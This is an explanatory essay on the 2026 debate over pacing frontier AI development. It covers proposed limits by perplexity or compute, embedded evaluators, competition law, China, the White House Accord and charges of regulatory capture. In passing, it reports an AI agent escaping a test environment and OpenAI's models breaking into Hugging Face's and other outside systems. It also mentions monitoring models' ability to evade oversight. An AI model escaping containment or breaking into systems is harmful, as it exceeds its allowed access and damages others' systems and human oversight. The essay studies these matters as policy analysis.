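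Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower perplexity than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

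OpenAI's history supports this objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit just above GPT-4's level could therefore have let GPT-5.2 through. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of ability began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that many governments were writing rules for a kind of progress that companies were moving away from.

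Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a much greater slowdown than a 14-day wait.

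Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse without making the model weaker. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because developers divide text into pieces in different ways and larger pieces are harder to guess. Suppose one company splits a passage into 100 pieces and its model has a perplexity of 4. If another company splits the passage into 50 pieces and its model gives the passage the same overall probability, that model has a perplexity of 16, although it predicts the text equally well. Inspectors could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character, but differences in training data would be harder to correct for.

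Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could reduce the safety margin even if it slowed the growth of models' abilities.

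He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gaps but give companies more to argue about than a single number would. Pachocki had already suggested basing the limits on loss and other measurements, so the two proposals overlap.

### Limiting computing power instead

A rule could also limit how much computing power companies use to improve their models. Lifland prefers this kind of limit to one based on what the models can do. Companies could use the rest of their computing power for safety research or for serving customers. If a company in Gan's scenario moved computing power away from developing stronger models and raised the share that serves customers from 45% to 55%, it could serve 22% more customers, so slower frontier progress could speed up diffusion. But companies buy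 many of their chips because investors expect better models. If investors lost interest, the companies might buy fewer chips and might not have the extra computing power to redirect.

Such a rule needs a definition of research that improves models, and companies would have a strong reason to describe that research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest and hardest to evade. They would still exclude some safety work, product development and access for outsiders from the count, so that companies could keep making their models safer. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss research that speeds up AI.

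### Who would check the companies

All of these rules need someone who can see inside the companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators, whose role resembles that of bank supervisors, could see when a company finished training a model and how its staff then used it, which is most of the information needed to enforce a waiting period. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that they should also monitor how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

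An early test showed that this can work, but also that the public has to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. If a limit depended on whether a company's safeguards were adequate, outsiders would want to judge the evidence for themselves. Withholding details would matter less for a waiting period, because an evaluator could confirm a 90-day wait without revealing how the company trained the model.

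### Competition law and foreign rivals

American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. A company can also adopt a limit alone, which is how Kaplan understands Pachocki's proposal, but then its rivals can carry on.

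According to Constantin, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models on its own in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and described the resulting competitive disadvantage as "real". It wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

American law would not bind companies in China. According to Parekh, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of their Chinese rivals. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would use up about a third of a 12-month lead, or more than two-thirds of a 6-month one. A slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would slow its companies too, while seeking an agreement with its government.

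Lifland doubts this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Countries would then need to verify one another's compliance, which is much harder than placing evaluators in a few companies that have invited them. For example, outsiders can measure the perplexity of a Chinese company's models only if it has published the weights.

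A Chinese lead in AI would affect American power and security more directly than it would affect growth. American businesses can raise their output with a model built abroad, if their government allows it, just as South Korea grew by adopting methods invented elsewhere. The danger of falling behind is therefore a reason to keep a slowdown short or negotiate one with China, but it isn't evidence that a slowdown would leave the world much poorer.

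## How the dispute divides the AI industry

Almost everyone who runs a leading AI company expects the technology to make the world richer. But industry leaders, officials and critics disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether companies can control it while competing, and what China would do if American companies slowed down.

### What happened in 2026

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the plan, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026).

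On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports more than 1,200 signatories, while Stanciuc puts the number at 1,134. They included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

The letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the industry to be able to slow down later, with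 a neutral party checking that every company did so.

The government was already restricting some releases. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan says these interventions had few rules and little transparency.

In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning of the dangers of AI. Amodei published his first essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later, Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to Berkowitz. Hassabis thought that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct". Musk's support was surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier joint calls, although in 2023 he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the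 most powerful models.

Trump replied on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday he phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax", according to *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026).

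On 29 September, leaders of six companies joined Trump at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day.) Amodei, Musk and Huang signed, along with Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies with frontier models should have:

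1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

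The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". That day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

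None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which helps explain how people on both sides could support the accord. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that ignored the accord would face no automatic penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers.

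By late October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). On 5 November, ABC News reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as it had the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Anthropic's shares began trading later that month.

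On 30 November, less than two weeks after that debut, Amodei published his second essay, which called for legislation and disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next model. He wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on superintelligence the same day. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement that people must always control AI.

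That week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said "there is no path forward without regulation". Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that American politicians had passed no new laws on the subject in the eleven weeks since the first essay.

### Those who want speed

Trump, Sacks, Huang and Andreessen all want AI to advance quickly, but for different reasons. Andreessen comes closest to claiming that a stable society needs continued growth. Of the four, only he predicts social collapse if growth stops, in his 2023 manifesto. Sacks wrote in May that stopping progress in AI would halt the American economy, and Trump warned against killing the Golden Goose, but both were talking about prosperity. People can agree with them without believing that a democracy collapses when it grows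 slowly.

Trump and Sacks also cite competition with China. On 12 September, Sacks and other prominent technology investors and commentators argued that a slowdown would let less cautious adversaries catch up. This argument could hold even if AI added nothing to growth, and even if it were very dangerous, because a dangerous technology might be worse in a rival's hands. But it would be much weaker if China agreed to slow down and let others verify it. Trump's administration has taken a small step toward such cooperation by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised the move.

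Huang's main reason is that he doubts the danger. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science". No experiment can show in advance that AI will cause human extinction, so his objection to confident predictions of disaster is fair, but it also applies to confident predictions that AI is safe.

Huang is more moderate than Trump about lesser dangers. He said people should take whistleblowers seriously, praised Coxon's "great courage", and thought companies should slow down or pause "if they feel that their company is out of control". At the White House he said "safety is how trust is earned", which is close to Amodei's idea of a race to the top. If Huang is right, companies have good commercial reasons to be safe, at least where customers can see the difference.

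The technology analyst Ben Thompson objects on more philosophical grounds. In *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), he criticises the view that everyone who may ever exist matters as much as people alive today, because it makes almost any precaution seem worthwhile and leaves no room for innovation or freedom. He prefers "doubt in our ability to foresee the future" and faith that people will solve problems as they arise. His criticism is a good reason to distrust calculations that depend on trillions of future people, but caution can be justified without them because people alive today also have a lot to lose.

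Someone can want fast AI progress and still support a slowdown. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) sums up his position as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One argument for this is that a serious accident could lead to a harsh ban. If three months of extra testing removed a one-in-ten chance of a ten-year ban, it would save a net nine months on average.

### Those who want a controlled pace

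Amodei accepts much of what both sides say. He expects AI to greatly speed up economic growth and thinks competition makes the technology more dangerous. In his September essay, he writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast is "reckless".

He has not always supported slowing down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. He compares using those models for this research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so he now considers extra time worth having.

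Amodei's position depends on the belief that careful developers can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his assertion that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The lack of argument is a serious gap, because someone who thinks the risk will stay high has little reason to prefer Amodei's slowdown to a ban.

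He also accepts part of the argument from China. He thinks democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead allows, unless China slows down too. But he argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares a deal to do so to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how he ranks possible agreements by difficulty. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

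Amodei doesn't assume that growth will benefit everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's proposals in June included a larger safety net and wage insurance, which replaces part of the income people lose when they have to take lower-paid jobs. Measures like these address the risk that AI-driven growth could unsettle politics by enriching owners while wages fall.

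Altman and Brockman worry that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, careful training and testing may not be enough, and people may also have to limit how capable AI becomes. In this respect their argument is closer than Amodei's to the case for a ban, though they would raise the limits over time.

Hassabis has been less specific. He supports common testing and human control, and says he looks forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", without specifying how much slower he would go.

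### Those who want a halt or a ban

People who want a halt doubt that a modest slowdown would give developers enough time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter that Musk signed, published a statement in October 2025 calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its signatories would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

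In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that this would cover existing products. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely.

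Supporters of a ban can still favor economic growth. Under a ban on superintelligence alone, businesses could keep adopting existing models, and developers could improve those models up to the limit set by the ban. A law that also banned today's best models would do much more economic damage, because companies would lose tools they already use.

Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". A halt may well be infeasible without China, but so is a long slowdown. A treaty limiting the speed of AI development and a treaty banning superintelligence would both need inspectors to monitor chips and training in every major country. The ban might even be easier to enforce, since inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was training such a system, not measure how fast each company was improving. Whether a halt is undesirable depends on how dangerous AI would be after the longest slowdown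 that governments could agree on.

### Critics who distrust the companies

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom and believes Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise them if they hindered the company. Karpf wrote before Anthropic's share offering and said Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

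Karpf's most practical objection concerns the embedded evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators to apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in the company.

He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned about as much from advising Enron as from auditing it, so it risked losing a valuable client if its audit was strict. Banks have embedded supervisors too, but Karpf points out that theirs have the government's power behind them.

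This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and it also applies to the outside auditors in the White House Accord. But Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. By June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. A law could have companies pay a fee to the government, which would then choose the evaluators, set their salaries and make them wait before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

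Other critics see the slowdown as a business decision. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson thinks the companies are genuinely concerned about safety, but that a slowdown would also solve problems caused by how quickly models are improving.

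One of these problems is what he calls the capability overhang. The term usually means that models can already do more than people have learned to do with them, so companies could earn more by building better products around existing models. Those products depend on a harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Thompson had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to make large profits by designing models and harnesses together. Microsoft's chief executive has since told him that Microsoft's harness works with models from several companies. If customers can easily swap models, a company that spends billions to lead for two months may gain very little.

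The following table compares the camps. It simplifies the views of people who don't always agree with their allies.

| Camp | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | How to control the companies | Main reason for the preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Sacks | Trump says no, Sacks calls the panic a political ploy | Self-regulation | The economy and China |
| Huang | Doubts the worst predictions | Companies slow down if they lose control | Broad gains from AI |
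| Andreessen | Denies that AI will turn on people | As few limits as possible | Growth prevents collapse, and AI saves lives |
| Amodei, Altman and Hassabis | Yes, but developers can reduce the risk | Common rules and outside checks | Large gains if safeguards keep up |
| Supporters of a halt or ban | Yes, and a modest slowdown is not enough | Prohibition | No gain justifies the risk |
| Karpf | Agrees that AI could do serious harm | Government enforcement that companies don't design | Distrust of the industry |

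### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to regulate. Sacks argues that Amodei's rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would be impractical for the many small custom models businesses now use. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

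Carney makes a similar charge in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026). He argues that big companies don't need to capture the regulations because they are the "father" of them.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by applying the costly rules only to companies that train frontier models, which would exempt the businesses Sacks mentions. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A wider exemption would weaken the charge of regulatory capture, but it may also leave a larger number of dangerous models outside the rules.

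Rules can also hurt the company that proposes them. The fixed costs of compliance help all large companies against newcomers, but Amodei's thresholds of ability could take away the advantage of a leader such as Anthropic, which might have to wait at a threshold while its rivals caught up. Amodei's request that states be free to pass stricter laws is also hard to explain as self-interest alone, since big companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, although a small rival would find it harder to comply with them all.

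On 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. This test is unfair because in a prisoner's dilemma even a sincere company may refuse to slow down alone.

The companies partly met the challenge. OpenAI temporarily paused work on its most capable models, and Anthropic postponed its next one by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Sacks still repeated the charge. He could fairly reply that six weeks is short. The AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only a few days, which supports that reply.

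### What each side stands to gain

Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies many of the chips that power AI and could lose sales if developers slowed down. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and he wants to protect start-ups, the kind of company that venture capitalists invest in. Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to Basu.

People who warn about AI may gain too. Huang suggested in September that alarm about AI and cybersecurity helps companies sell protection, asking "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Evaluators would get more work if the law required their services. According to Berkowitz, legislators also saw "points to be won" by cracking down on AI before the November elections. Sacks went further, suggesting that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy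 for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. In its prospectus for potential investors, it described how it could become worth more than $2 trillion, but also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks and gives them a reason to list every risk they can think of.

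Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private, and later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This reason is plausible because a private company doesn't have to report profits every quarter or risk a fall in its share price after a delay.

But staying private doesn't remove the pressure to grow. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. To double their money, those investors would need the company to be worth at least $2.8 trillion. On the day of the White House Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings that people inside the company gave them months before its models first broke into outside systems. OpenAI was private at the time,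 so delaying a share offering doesn't guarantee caution.

### Why an interest does not refute an argument

A claim isn't false just because the person making it has something to gain. Huang has Nvidia's chip sales to protect when he says AI won't destroy humanity, and Amodei has Anthropic's lead to protect when he warns that it might. They can't both be wrong, because AI either could cause a catastrophe or couldn't.

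People can also support the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both benefited from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers made more money when legal shops were closed. We can't tell from the bootleggers' profits whether the laws reduced drinking. Similarly, Anthropic might profit from a law that also made AI safer.

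A speaker's interests matter more when outsiders can't check a claim themselves. Anyone can check the arithmetic in Sacks's argument about fixed costs, so his investments are irrelevant to it. But outsiders can't see most of the evidence for Anthropic's claim that its monitoring works, so they have good reason to discount the claim until someone independent has checked it.

A company's actions are better evidence of its beliefs when they require it to give something up. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's leaders sincerely believe AI is dangerous. Sincere leaders would call for regulation 90% of the time, and insincere ones 60% of the time because the call is good publicity. Sincere leaders would delay a major model 50% of the time, and insincere ones 10% of the time.

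| What the observer sees | Chance that the leaders are sincere |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| A call for regulation | 27% |
| A costly delay | 56% |

Even a sincere company may be wrong about the danger, so the delay is mainly evidence of its leaders' sincerity. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest also deserve more weight. Huang's view that a company should pause if it feels out of control is more informative than his view that the worst fears are unscientific, because only the second helps him sell chips.

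### Altman in 2013 and 2026

In 2013, Altman argued that democracy needs growth and that growth comes mainly from technology. He now wants to limit how quickly and how far the most powerful technology advances. The two views are consistent as long as the economy can grow fast enough under those limits, for example because more businesses adopt existing models. Altman didn't name a minimum growth rate in 2013, but he was unhappy with 2%.

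In that case, he says he would choose control. Constantin says that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This fits his original reason for wanting growth, which was to let voters govern themselves without fighting over a fixed total. If people lost control of AI, they could no longer govern themselves, however rich they were.

Altman's concern about AI isn't new, either. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He therefore held both views within two years of each other, well before OpenAI had anything to sell.

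He seems to have changed his mind about what growth does for a company. In 2013, he wrote that it cushions mistakes and eases internal tensions. In 2026, he kept OpenAI off the stock market so it could make better decisions about safety, which suggests he now thinks investor pressure can also cause mistakes.

His views on regulation have changed more often. In May 2023, he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI. In 2025, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Now he wants companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each limit. This position is harder to reconcile with his 2025 statement than with anything in the 2013 post, unless he objects to government approval but not to industry-wide limits, or thinks the models have become much more dangerous since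 2025.
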